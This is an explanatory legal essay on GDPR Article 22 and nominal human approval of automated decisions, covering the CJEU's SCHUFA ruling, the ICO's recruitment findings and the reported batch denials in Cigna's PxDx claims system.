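# Rubber-stamp human approval and the rules on solely automated decisions

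## What Article 22 restricts and what a human signature changes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions with serious consequences for a person when they are based solely on automated processing, meaning that software makes them without human involvement. Because of the word "solely", an organisation that puts a human somewhere in the process may escape the restriction.

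Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software checks her income and payment history, places her below the bank's threshold and sends a refusal within seconds, without any employee seeing the application. Article 22 applies, and the bank has broken the law unless one of three exceptions applies. Even then, it must normally have a person reconsider her case if she asks, and it must explain to her how the software works.

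Now the bank has the same software, with the same data and threshold, send the refusal to a clerk's screen, and the clerk clicks "confirm". The woman receives the same letter. If the click counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing, so the bank needs no exception and owes her none of those extras under Article 22. If it doesn't count, her legal position is unchanged. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, the clerk must have discretion and actually use it, so a purely formal confirmation leaves the decision automated.

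### The three conditions

Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the body that determines why and how personal data are processed. The applicant is the data subject, the person whom the data concern. The software's processing of her application is profiling, defined on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as economic situation, health, reliability or performance at work. Article 22 does not forbid profiling itself, so a bank may calculate a score and leave an employee to weigh it.

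Article 22(1) gives the data subject a right not to have software alone, whether by profiling or by other automated processing, make a decision about her that has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted the article in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that Article 22(1) applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

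The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. According to recital 71, the part of the preamble that explains Article 22, a decision "may include a measure". Helbing defines a decision as a choice between at least two alternatives that has an effect in the outside world, which even software following a simple if-then rule can make. Lawyers disagree about whether the decision must also evaluate something about the person. The GDPR's predecessor stated this requirement explicitly, but Article 22 does not. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, explains that Article 22 is a rule against profiling if the requirement applies, and otherwise governs automated decisions about people in general. Helbing infers the requirement from recital 71, which would exclude a door lock that only compares fingerprints, but Article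 22 covers a loan refusal on either view.

Article 22 restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. A human signature is meant to take a decision out of that category, but the article does not specify how much human involvement is enough.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal position, for example by ending a contract. According to Helbing, the prevailing view is that refusing a loan has no legal effects, because it leaves the applicant's legal position unchanged. To fall under Article 22, the refusal must therefore have a similarly significant effect. It almost certainly does, since recital 71 lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as its first example. The second is online recruitment without any human intervention.

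It is less clear whether Article 22 covers favourable decisions. Helbing thinks it covers only adverse ones, and Djeffal reports authors on both sides. A 1992 draft of the earlier directive referred to decisions "adversely affecting" a person, but the final text omitted "adversely". That seems to me to support the broader view, though a customer whose loan was approved has little reason to complain.

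### Exceptions, safeguards and sensitive data

Article 22(2) lifts the restriction in three cases, and the list is exhaustive.

The first exception covers a decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject. Helbing takes "necessary" to mean indispensable, but he applies the test to the decision, not to its automation. The bank passes that test easily, because every lender has to decide on creditworthiness before it lends. If the automation itself had to be indispensable, a bank that could hire clerks to make the decision would struggle.

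The second exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law also sets suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. Germany has used this exception for some insurance benefits and for fully automated administrative acts, though it allows such acts only where officials have no discretion.

The third exception is explicit consent. Helbing holds that the consent must refer specifically to full automation, and that it is not freely given if the person has to accept the automated procedure to get the service. A bank that offers no other way to apply would therefore have a weak claim to valid consent.

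Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must give the data subject at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and the CJEU held that they include at least the same rights. This human intervention is a review on request after the software has decided, whereas human involvement in taking the decision keeps a case outside Article 22. The reviewer may uphold the decision, but in Helbing's view only after properly examining the merits, so a purely formal approval would not be enough.

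Article 22(4) further limits solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or trade union membership. Article 9 of the GDPR generally bans processing such data but allows it on ten grounds. Only two of these, explicit consent and substantial public interest, apply to solely automated decisions, and the controller must also have suitable safeguards.

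### What the applicant may learn

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets them elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks for access. The duties under Articles 13 and 14 arise without any request. The controller must give the information on logic "at least" for Article 22 decisions. It may offer this information more widely, but the wording doesn't plainly oblige it to.

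In February 2025 the Court clarified the duty under Article 15 in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Thomas Helbing's summary of the ruling, the controller must explain its procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula is not enough, but the controller does not have to publish the algorithm. If it claims trade secrecy, it may have to show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

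Recital 71 goes further than the articles by listing a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 does not contain this phrase, and lawyers disagree about whether the right exists. Helbing finds no general duty to give reasons, only a duty to show the person how the controller took her objections into account. Djeffal thinks no single answer fits every system, because a tax office that explained how its software picks out suspicious returns would teach people how to avoid detection. He would ask in each case which safeguard protects the person best, which may sometimes be independent oversight.

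### Where the rule came from

The French parliament passed the first rule of this kind in 1978, after a news report exposed SAFARI, a government plan to link the data it held on citizens through a single identifier. Djeffal's history shows that the word "sole" was there from the start, but only in the rule for administrations and private bodies, which could use an automated profile as long as it was not their only basis. French courts could not base a judgment of someone's conduct on such a profile at all. The legislators feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a version of the rule to every member state. In explaining its 1992 draft, the European Commission had warned that the machine's result looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. A rule on solely automated decisions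 is an odd remedy for that problem, because it arises when a human does take part. During the drafting of the GDPR, the European Parliament proposed to cover profiling-based decisions that rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final compromise kept only "solely".

### Why a controller would want to stay outside

The table compares the bank's position in the two versions of the loan, assuming the clerk in the second version really is involved.

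| Duty | Software alone | Software and an involved clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Exception under Article 22(2) | Required | Not required |
| Human review, hearing and contest under Article 22(3) | Required under the contract and consent exceptions | Not required |
| Sensitive data | Two permitted grounds | The ten general grounds of Article 9 |
| Information on the logic involved | Required | Not clearly required |
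| Lawful basis under Article 6 | Required | Required |
| Fairness, accuracy and the other principles of Article 5 | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment under Article 35 | Required for systematic and extensive evaluation | The same |
| Access to her own data under Article 15 | Required | Required |

The lower half of the table matters because a human signature never exempts a controller from the GDPR as a whole. The bank still needs a lawful basis, such as a contract or a legitimate interest, and must keep its data accurate. The duty to assess risks in advance covers evaluations "based on automated processing", without the word "solely", so it still applies when a clerk approves the decision. If the bank relies on legitimate interests, the applicant can also object to the profiling under Article 21.

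A clerk's click takes a few seconds, whereas a lender covered by Article 22 has to pay staff to reopen cases and has to explain a scoring method that it may regard as a trade secret. Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) argues that credit agencies would still have serious additional obligations even if an exception made their scoring lawful. A breach of Article 22 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

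The incentive to add a human signature is probably strongest where no exception is available. A welfare office has no contract with the people who apply to it, and its power over them makes free consent doubtful. It therefore needs an authorising law, and in Germany that law doesn't cover discretionary decisions. If a German office wants software to settle those cases, its only remaining option is to have a person sign the decisions.

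### A right to invoke or a prohibition

Article 22(1) is worded as a "right" and appears in the chapter on the rights of the data subject. Some commentators therefore read it as a right that a person has to invoke, like the right to object. On that reading, the bank could refuse loans by software and would have to change this practice only for applicants who complained. Djeffal points out that a controller could be tempted to break the rule in the hope that few people would use their right.

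The other reading treats the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. Helbing supports this reading by arguing that people can't assert a right they have never heard of, and that Article 22(4) forbids certain uses of sensitive data whether or not anyone objects. The consent exception also supports this reading, since it would be strange to require explicit consent to something that is allowed until the person objects. The CJEU adopted this reading in SCHUFA, calling the provision "a prohibition in principle" that individuals don't need to invoke.

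The bank must therefore qualify for an exception and have the safeguards in place before the software refuses its first applicant, or else involve a person in every refusal, including those no one would have challenged.

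## How nominal approval is built into a process

If a person really examines every refusal, the expense cancels much of what the bank saved by using software. Nominal approval, in which a person formally signs off on each decision but has no real influence on it, is cheaper. Organisations arrive at it in several ways, sometimes even when the people involved work conscientiously.

### What the reviewer sees and can change

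The simplest form of nominal approval is a click to confirm a decision that has already been made. The bank's clerk sees a name, a score, the word "refuse" and a button marked "confirm". She may also have a button for sending the case back, but nothing on the screen gives her a reason to press it. She has no information of her own to weigh against the score, so the outcome is already fixed. A user who is asked to confirm an AI agent's action can be in the same position.

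In batch approval, a clerk sees a list of 50 refusals and signs them all at once. She can usually take a case off the list, but she would have to open the files to find out which refusals are wrong, and batch approval is meant to save her that work.

A bank may instead have people review only a sample. Suppose its staff draw 200 of 10,000 refusals at random, read them carefully and reverse ten. Only those 200 applicants have had a human decision. At the same error rate, the bank wrongly refused about 490 of the other 9,800. Sampling is a sensible way to check software, but it doesn't help applicants outside the sample unless the bank reopens their cases.

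The gap is harder to notice if the software selects which cases people review, such as those close to the threshold. An applicant whose file wrongly contains a stranger's unpaid debts may score far below the threshold, so nobody reviews her case.

Some reviewers read every file but can't act on what they find. A junior clerk may be able to confirm a refusal alone but need a manager's signature to approve a loan despite a low score. Other reviewers have the authority to overrule the software but can't see the file, so they would have to guess. The campaign group Privacy International (2017), commenting on draft EU guidance, argued that even considering all the input and output data does not demonstrate meaningful involvement, and that the system must also be interpretable. A clerk who sees 40 data fields and a score of 512 still doesn't know whether an error in one field changed the outcome.

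People also take part before the software runs. A clerk types in the applicant's income, or a credit manager sets the threshold at 600, without seeing the decision that follows. In 2020, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used a statistical model to allocate school grades during the pandemic. According to Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making*, Ofqual argued that the grades were not solely automated because teachers had generated some of the inputs. The article objects that virtually every real system uses human-generated inputs, so Ofqual's reading would leave Article 22 with very little to cover. Ofqual dropped the model after widespread criticism, which made the question moot.

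The same objection applies to the manager who sets the threshold. Her choice may matter more than anything a clerk does later, but people choose the rules for all software, and she has not considered any particular applicant. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reached this conclusion about recruitment software in 2026. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on hiring, the ICO reasons that specialists configure a scoring model long before any decision about a real candidate, so their work cannot alter a specific outcome.

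Finally, a bank may review a refusal only after the applicant complains. The reviewer may have the whole file, an hour to consider it and the power to reverse the decision. But the bank has already turned the applicant down by then, and refusals that draw no complaint are never reviewed.

### Why the review has to come before the effect

Human involvement counts only if it comes after the software's output and before the decision takes effect. According to the ICO's *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness?*, in most cases the person must come in after the automated result and deal with the actual outcome, which excludes a clerk who only types in data. Under the ICO's recruitment findings, the person must also be able to influence the decision before the organisation applies it.

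A human review that happens after a decision has taken effect counts at most as the intervention a person can request under Article 22(3). *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives an example in which John's software has shaped Jane's insurance contract. John can protect Jane's interests by running a phone line on which she can ask a human to reconsider, but the original decision remains automated, so he still needs an exception to the rule against solely automated decisions.

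The mere availability of a later review does not make the first decision human. If it did, any controller that offered the review required by Article 22(3) would fall outside Article 22 and so would no longer have to offer it.

A bank could instead delay the effect of the software's result. It might write to applicants that it intends to refuse them in 14 days and have a clerk examine the case of anyone who objects. Objectors would get human involvement before the refusal takes effect, but for applicants who stay silent, the software's result would take effect on the fifteenth day without it.

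### How much time a file gets

Staffing strongly affects whether reviewers can examine a decision before approving it. Suppose a lender issues 10,000 refusals a week and employs four reviewers, each with 30 hours a week for reviewing. Their combined 120 hours allow about 43 seconds per file. In that time a reviewer has to open the file, read the applicant's income and payment history, compare them with the score and record a conclusion.

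At ten minutes a file, the same 10,000 refusals would take about 1,667 hours to review, which is full-time work for 56 reviewers. The lender's four reviewers could examine 720 files a week at that pace, about 7% of the total.

An average of 43 seconds does not by itself prove that the approval is nominal, because some refusals are easy. If 9,500 of the applicants are plainly ineligible, for instance because they are under 18, a reviewer might confirm each of those refusals in ten seconds. The remaining 500 files would then get about 11 minutes each. But somebody has to separate the easy files from the hard ones. If the software does it, the reviewers give real attention only to the cases it picks out, and they spend just ten seconds on any file it has wrongly marked as easy.

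### Cigna's PxDx system

The American health insurer Cigna used batch approval on a large scale, according to a March 2023 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The investigation drew on internal records and interviews with former staff, and Cigna disputes it. Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system lists the tests and treatments that the company accepts for particular diagnoses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

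Former employees said that Cigna's directors signed PxDx denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna also sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

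The system made it worthwhile to deny small claims. An ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. Before any medical director had seen one of the claims, officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year of claims that Cigna had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million.

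Appeals corrected some mistakes, but slowly. Cigna denied coverage to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would not be reviewed again.

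Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports a later statement from Cigna that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

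Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. Such a review would be more than a blind signature, and a missing diagnosis code may not take long to verify. Even so, the true average would have to be 36 times the reported one to reach the 43 seconds in the example above.

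The court has not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. In March 2025 it dismissed the patients' main claim, which was for benefits under their insurance plans, and removed three of the six named plaintiffs. It let two other claims continue, one for breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and one under California's Unfair Competition Law. A fourth plaintiff left on 12 August under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). The remaining two want to represent a class of patients with similar denials. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) of 24 August, both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their brief on that question by 29 October 2026, with replies running into March 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

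US insurance and benefits law governs the dispute, not the GDPR. The plaintiffs read a California statute as requiring a licensed physician to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. On that reading, a rubber stamp would itself be a breach. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the same facts would show only that the decision was solely automated, and the insurer could still try to rely on an exception.

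### When software settles some cases and people settle the rest

In Cigna's system, every denial at least appeared on a doctor's screen. But many organisations use software at an early stage and people at a later one, so some cases never reach a person. Binns and Veale (2021) analysed such multi-stage systems in *Is That Your Final Decision?* and identified five complications for Article 22.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software rejects 700 of them, and a recruiter reads the other 300 applications and hires ten people. The employer can truthfully say that a human chose whom to hire. Binns and Veale's first complication is that human input can be adequate for the process in general but absent for some of the people in it, here the 700. Their second is that Article 22 does not make clear which step in such a process is "the decision". If each rejection counts as a decision, software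 made 700 of them, but if the decision is whom to hire, the recruiter made it.

The third complication is whether a decision must actually affect a person or only have the potential to. The software could have rejected any of the 1,000 applicants, and it rejected 700. If a potential effect is enough, all 1,000 were subject to a significant automated decision. If only actual effects count, only the 700 rejected applicants were, and the employer can't tell which applicants Article 22 protects until the software has run.

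The last two complications concern people whose cases do reach a human. Early automation can rule out some outcomes before a human sees the case, for example if the software assigns applicants to a salary band that the recruiter can't change. A legal test that covers only the final step can also miss how earlier steps shaped the human's choices. Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Disconnect Between 'Upstream' Automation and Legal Protection Against Automated Decision Making*, considers this perhaps the most significant of the five. Her review mentions software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay and passes the result to a human who decides on insurance or credit. The problem is even harder when one company produces the score and another makes the decision, as in SCHUFA.

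*When Is a Decision Automated?* describes a tool that the UK's visa system used between 2015 and 2020 to sort applicants into three risk levels before officials decided their cases. Officials made every decision, but they already knew the applicant's risk level.

The ICO's recruitment findings show that selective automation can also arise without a separate automated stage. In its case study, a hiring manager can see every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green score, and she has been trained to review them all. She reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, so on this approach a manager can make human decisions about some candidates and rubber-stamp others using the same screen.

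Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can interpret the rules clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic systems. The ICO's answer is to require meaningful human involvement for each candidate. This deals well with the first complication but helps less with the fourth and fifth, where a person considers every case but the software has already narrowed the options.

### Evasion and decay

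Some controllers design the human step so that it cannot affect the result. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims it handled, and that manual review would have required hiring many more medical directors. Another former official recalled thinking that the system "might fall into a legal gray zone", though Cigna's lawyers approved it. If these accounts are accurate, Cigna never intended the person signing to review the claims.

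Other controllers set up a real review that deteriorates. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* describes the ICO's findings from its contact with more than 30 employers. Most believed their software only supported human decisions, and they generally required managers to look at the scores and select candidates by hand. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

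Pressure from managers can have the same effect on a reviewer who wants to be careful. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, describe Debby Day, who had worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years. She reviewed requests that nurses had already screened, rather than PxDx batches, and she opened the files. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, which prevented an almost certain denial. Cigna tracked its doctors' time by the minute, and Day said her bosses warned her in 2020 that she could lose her job if she didn't work faster.

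The difference between evasion and decay hardly matters to the person refused, because Article 22 depends on how the controller made the decision, not on why the review was empty. Intent matters more for the penalty, because Article 83 of the GDPR requires regulators to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. It also affects the remedy. More staff and lower targets can repair a review that has decayed, but they won't help if the reviewer has no power to change the result. Evasion and decay can be hard to tell apart, however, because a lender that knows how many refusals it issues and how many reviewers it employs can calculate the 43 seconds per review before the first file arrives.

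## When a score is itself the decision: the SCHUFA ruling

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency instead of calculating them, so one company runs the software and another sends the refusal. The agency can argue that it only supplies information, and the lender that its own staff decide. If both arguments succeed, Article 22 applies to neither company. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU rejected the agency's argument but didn't settle how much the lender's staff have to do for the decision to count as theirs.

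### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores consumers for banks, retailers and other businesses. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the others in the group have. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

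The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score (85.96%, according to Genicot on Verfassungsblog) and outlined its method in general terms. It would not disclose which data it had used or how much weight each item carried, because it regarded this as a trade secret. It added that it only sent information to its clients, who made the actual decisions.

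In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), the German rule on scoring. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU in October 2021 how to interpret Article 22.

The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic under Article 15. The lender might have to, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court therefore asked whether producing a score is "already" a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The CJEU repeated the court's phrase "draws strongly" in its answer without defining it.

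### The Advocate General's opinion

Before the CJEU rules, an Advocate General gives it an independent, non-binding opinion. In *Conclusions de l'avocat général M. Priit Pikamäe*, Pikamäe (2023) thought that whether the score or the refusal is the decision depends on how the lender organises its process. He considered it crucial whether the score predetermines the lender's answer. If the lender's internal rules leave its staff no room to depart from the score, the staff only apply a result that the agency has already reached. He thought it would then be "excessive formalism" to treat the refusal as the decision just because the lender formally issues it.

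Pikamäe also wrote that, because of the word "solely", the automated processing must be the only element that justifies how the lender treats the applicant. That can be true even if a person takes part, as long as the person cannot influence the causal link between the processing and the final decision. A clerk who sees only a score and a "confirm" button fits this description. Pikamäe cited the legal scholar Katrin Blasek, who thinks Article 22 may apply where bank employees do not question an agency's scores.

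Pikamäe considered whether scores bind lenders in practice to be a question of fact for national courts. At the hearing, neither SCHUFA nor the Hesse commissioner could say clearly whether scores tend to predetermine lenders' decisions. He therefore relied on the Wiesbaden court's findings, and on that basis he considered the lender's own part in the decision purely formal.

Advocate General Pikamäe proposed that a score is a decision if the lender draws strongly on it "in accordance with consistent practice", in the English wording of the CJEU's press release (*Advocate General Pikamäe*, 2023). The judges left that qualification out of their answer.

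### How the Court reached its answer

The judges reached the same conclusion on 7 December 2023. They read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, even though SCHUFA itself does not grant or refuse loans.

The Court of Justice spent only one paragraph on the "solely automated" condition. It treated the condition as met because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described the scores as automated.

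To show that the score affected OQ significantly, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". They held that a score with such a "determining role" is itself a decision under Article 22. Genicot finds the order of this reasoning curious. Whether a score determines if the applicant gets the loan would seem to show whether it is a decision at all, but the judges discussed this when considering the score's effects.

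The judges then checked the result against the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, including discrimination. If scoring were only preparation for the lender's decision, an agency could produce scores that practically settle loan applications without needing an exception or offering any safeguards. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and her lender generally would not have one. The judges saw a risk that Article 22 would be circumvented and a "lacuna in legal protection".

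The judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so when a lender draws strongly on SCHUFA's scores, SCHUFA needs an exception even if no consumer complains.

### What the Court left open about human involvement

The Court treated the agency's score, rather than the lender's refusal, as the "decision". It did not define how much human involvement a decision needs before it is no longer "solely" automated.

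The Court applied the word "solely" only to the making of the score, in which no human took part. The role of the lender's clerk matters to a different condition, whether the score significantly affects the applicant. If the clerk weighs income and savings and often lends despite a low score, the score does not determine the outcome, so the agency has not made a decision. If the clerk confirms nearly every refusal, the score does determine the outcome, and the agency has made a decision even though the clerk signed the refusal.

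The judgment records only that a third party refused the loan and that low scores generally lead to refusal. Some commentary gives the impression that the Court assessed a real clerk's review and found it too weak. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* states that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan, a finding that the judgment does not contain.

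An agency might respond to the ruling by having its own employees rubber-stamp each score before it goes out. Pikamäe's opinion suggests that this would not work. He considered the scores solely automated because nothing indicated that a human's individual assessment had decisively shaped them, and an employee who merely releases a score doesn't shape it either.

The Court has been more specific about human review in other areas of law. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the Court's judges, describes a 2022 ruling on the automated comparison of airline passenger data with police databases and risk criteria. In 2018 and 2019, five out of six people the system flagged were false matches. The Court required officials to review each match individually and follow clear rules. If an official and the software disagree, the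 official's result takes precedence. These requirements would rule out most of the bank clerk's clicks, but the Court derived them from a directive on passenger data and did not extend them to Article 22 in SCHUFA.

### The narrow and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, the ruling covers only agency scores that practically settle the lender's decision, and Article 22 does not apply if a person still has a real choice. The Higher Regional Court in Munich (OLG München) took this view in an order of 25 February 2025, *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025). The court considered whether the person deciding still exercises discretion, or whether anything besides the score influences the decision. The order was not a final judgment. It announced that the court intended to dismiss a consumer's appeal against SCHUFA and gave the consumer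 time to respond.

The best argument for the narrow reading rests on the word "solely". After Pikamäe's opinion and before the judgment, the German law firm Härting argued that a score does not trigger Article 22 merely by being the essential factor, because legislators had rejected the European Parliament's proposal to cover mainly automated decisions too. A court that treats heavy reliance as sufficient would be adding the coverage they rejected.

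On the broad reading, which Noguera shares, heavy reliance on an automated score brings a case within Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision. She writes that companies had assumed a final human step kept them outside the rule even if they relied heavily on the score. She thinks the ruling ended that assumption for scores from third parties, and expects it to affect health, insurance, housing and employment as well.

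The best argument for the broad reading is the Court's concern about circumvention. The judges considered what happens to applicants with low scores, regardless of who signs the refusal. If one signature were enough to remove the protection, any lender could avoid it by having someone click to confirm each refusal.

The table shows how the ruling applies to four kinds of lender that buy the same score.

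| What the lender does with a low score | Is the agency's score a decision? | Is the lender's refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses every applicant | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk confirms each refusal and cannot change it | Yes | The Court did not decide; on Pikamäe's reasoning, yes |
| A clerk can change the result but does so in 1% of cases | Disputed | Disputed |
| A clerk weighs other facts and often lends anyway | No | No |

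The two readings differ mainly in how they treat the clerk who changes 1% of results. Under the narrow reading, her power to decide otherwise may be enough to keep the decisions from being solely automated. Under the broad reading, the score is itself the decision, because she follows it in the other 99% of cases. Her override rate alone cannot establish which description is right, since she may have examined every file and agreed with the score for good reasons.

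### What "draws strongly" requires

The English word "strongly" may be weaker than the original. The case was in German, and the German answer uses "maßgeblich". Pikamäe wrote "de manière déterminante" in French. Both are closer to "decisively", while "strongly" could describe one weighty factor among several. The English judgment also refers to a "determining role", so the stricter meaning is probably right.

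The judgment's only measure of reliance on the score is that low scores lead to refusal "in almost all cases". The relevant figure is therefore the refusal rate among applicants with low scores. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with low scores, and refuses 196 of those 200. It also refuses 240 of the other 800, for example because the applicant offers no collateral. The refusal rate among low scorers is 98%, although the score matches the outcome in only 756 of all 1,000 cases, or about 76%. A lender could quote the lower figure to argue that the score is just one factor. But the Wiesbaden court had noted that banks sometimes refuse applicants with good scores, and it still considered the score decisive because of what happens to those with poor ones.

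Even 98% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. The lender might have refused 190 of the 200 anyway because their files show unpaid debts. The Munich court raised this possibility. SCHUFA sends its clients the underlying data with the score, and a serious payment default alone may be enough for a refusal. Asking about the causal link, as Pikamäe did, addresses this problem better than a percentage can. A lender could investigate that link by having staff decide a sample of applications without seeing the score, then comparing the results.

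Courts also have to choose whether to examine a lender's general practice or the individual case. The Munich court insists on the individual case, pointing out that the CJEU set no concrete criteria for when a score is decisive and left that assessment to national courts. But the evidence in SCHUFA was about general practice. The judgment does not describe how the bank handled OQ's own file, and Pikamäe's proposed answer referred expressly to the lender's consistent practice.

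### Who has to prove it

The consumer in Munich sought damages and a ban on SCHUFA producing any automated scores about them. They mentioned a rejected application for a Klarna payment card and a clothing order they could not pay for in instalments, but gave no dates or contract details. The court held that such a ban would require proof that the score decisively guides every credit decision about the consumer, now and in the future.

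The court doubted that this was true even of most credit decisions. German law requires lenders to consider income, assets and other circumstances when they check whether a borrower can repay, but that requirement is only weak evidence that they do so. The court had better grounds for doubt about online shopping, where a poor score usually means only that the customer has to pay in advance.

According to the court, the consumer could easily have named the companies involved and called their employees as witnesses. An applicant knows where she applied, but she doesn't know the lender's threshold or how often its staff depart from it, and an employee she calls as a witness may not know either.

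She has a counterargument under the GDPR. Article 5(2) requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it processes data lawfully, and the CJEU repeated this in SCHUFA. If scoring is lawful only when an exception applies or when lenders do not draw strongly on the scores, the agency arguably has to show which condition is met. The Munich court did not discuss this argument. The consumer federation vzbv wants legislators to settle the issue by making the law presume that the rules protecting consumers apply, as it proposes in *Bonitäts-Scoring fair und transparent gestalten* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

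A complaint to a regulator may be more promising than a lawsuit, because regulators can demand information from lenders. OQ complained to the Hesse commissioner, but when the judges in Luxembourg asked about lenders' practice more than four years later, the commissioner still had no clear answer.

### How an agency can know what its clients do

Under the ruling, an agency's duties depend on how others use its score. The same score may count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another. Genicot considers this hard to apply, because Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to inform people before it processes their data for this purpose. The agency may not yet know then whether its score will be a decision. Landlords, employers and insurers also use credit scores, in different ways.

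In SCHUFA's case, the difficulty is smaller than it looks. According to undisputed evidence in Munich, SCHUFA calculates a new score each time a client asks for one, and the result can vary by industry. SCHUFA therefore knows which client will receive each score and can ask how the client uses it.

The Munich court suggested that SCHUFA could have its clients promise contractually not to base a decision exclusively on a negative score and always to consider additional factors. This would help SCHUFA defend itself, but the promise is weaker than the legal test. A lender that glances at the applicant's employment status before refusing a loan has considered an additional factor, and may still draw strongly on the score. The clause could become another form of nominal approval unless SCHUFA checks how often low scorers get loans.

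Genicot proposes treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how others use the scores. His proposal would avoid the dispute about lenders' reliance on scores, but it would be hard to reconcile with Article 22, because a score that a lender ignores has no significant effect on anyone.

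### A score and a signature in the same organisation

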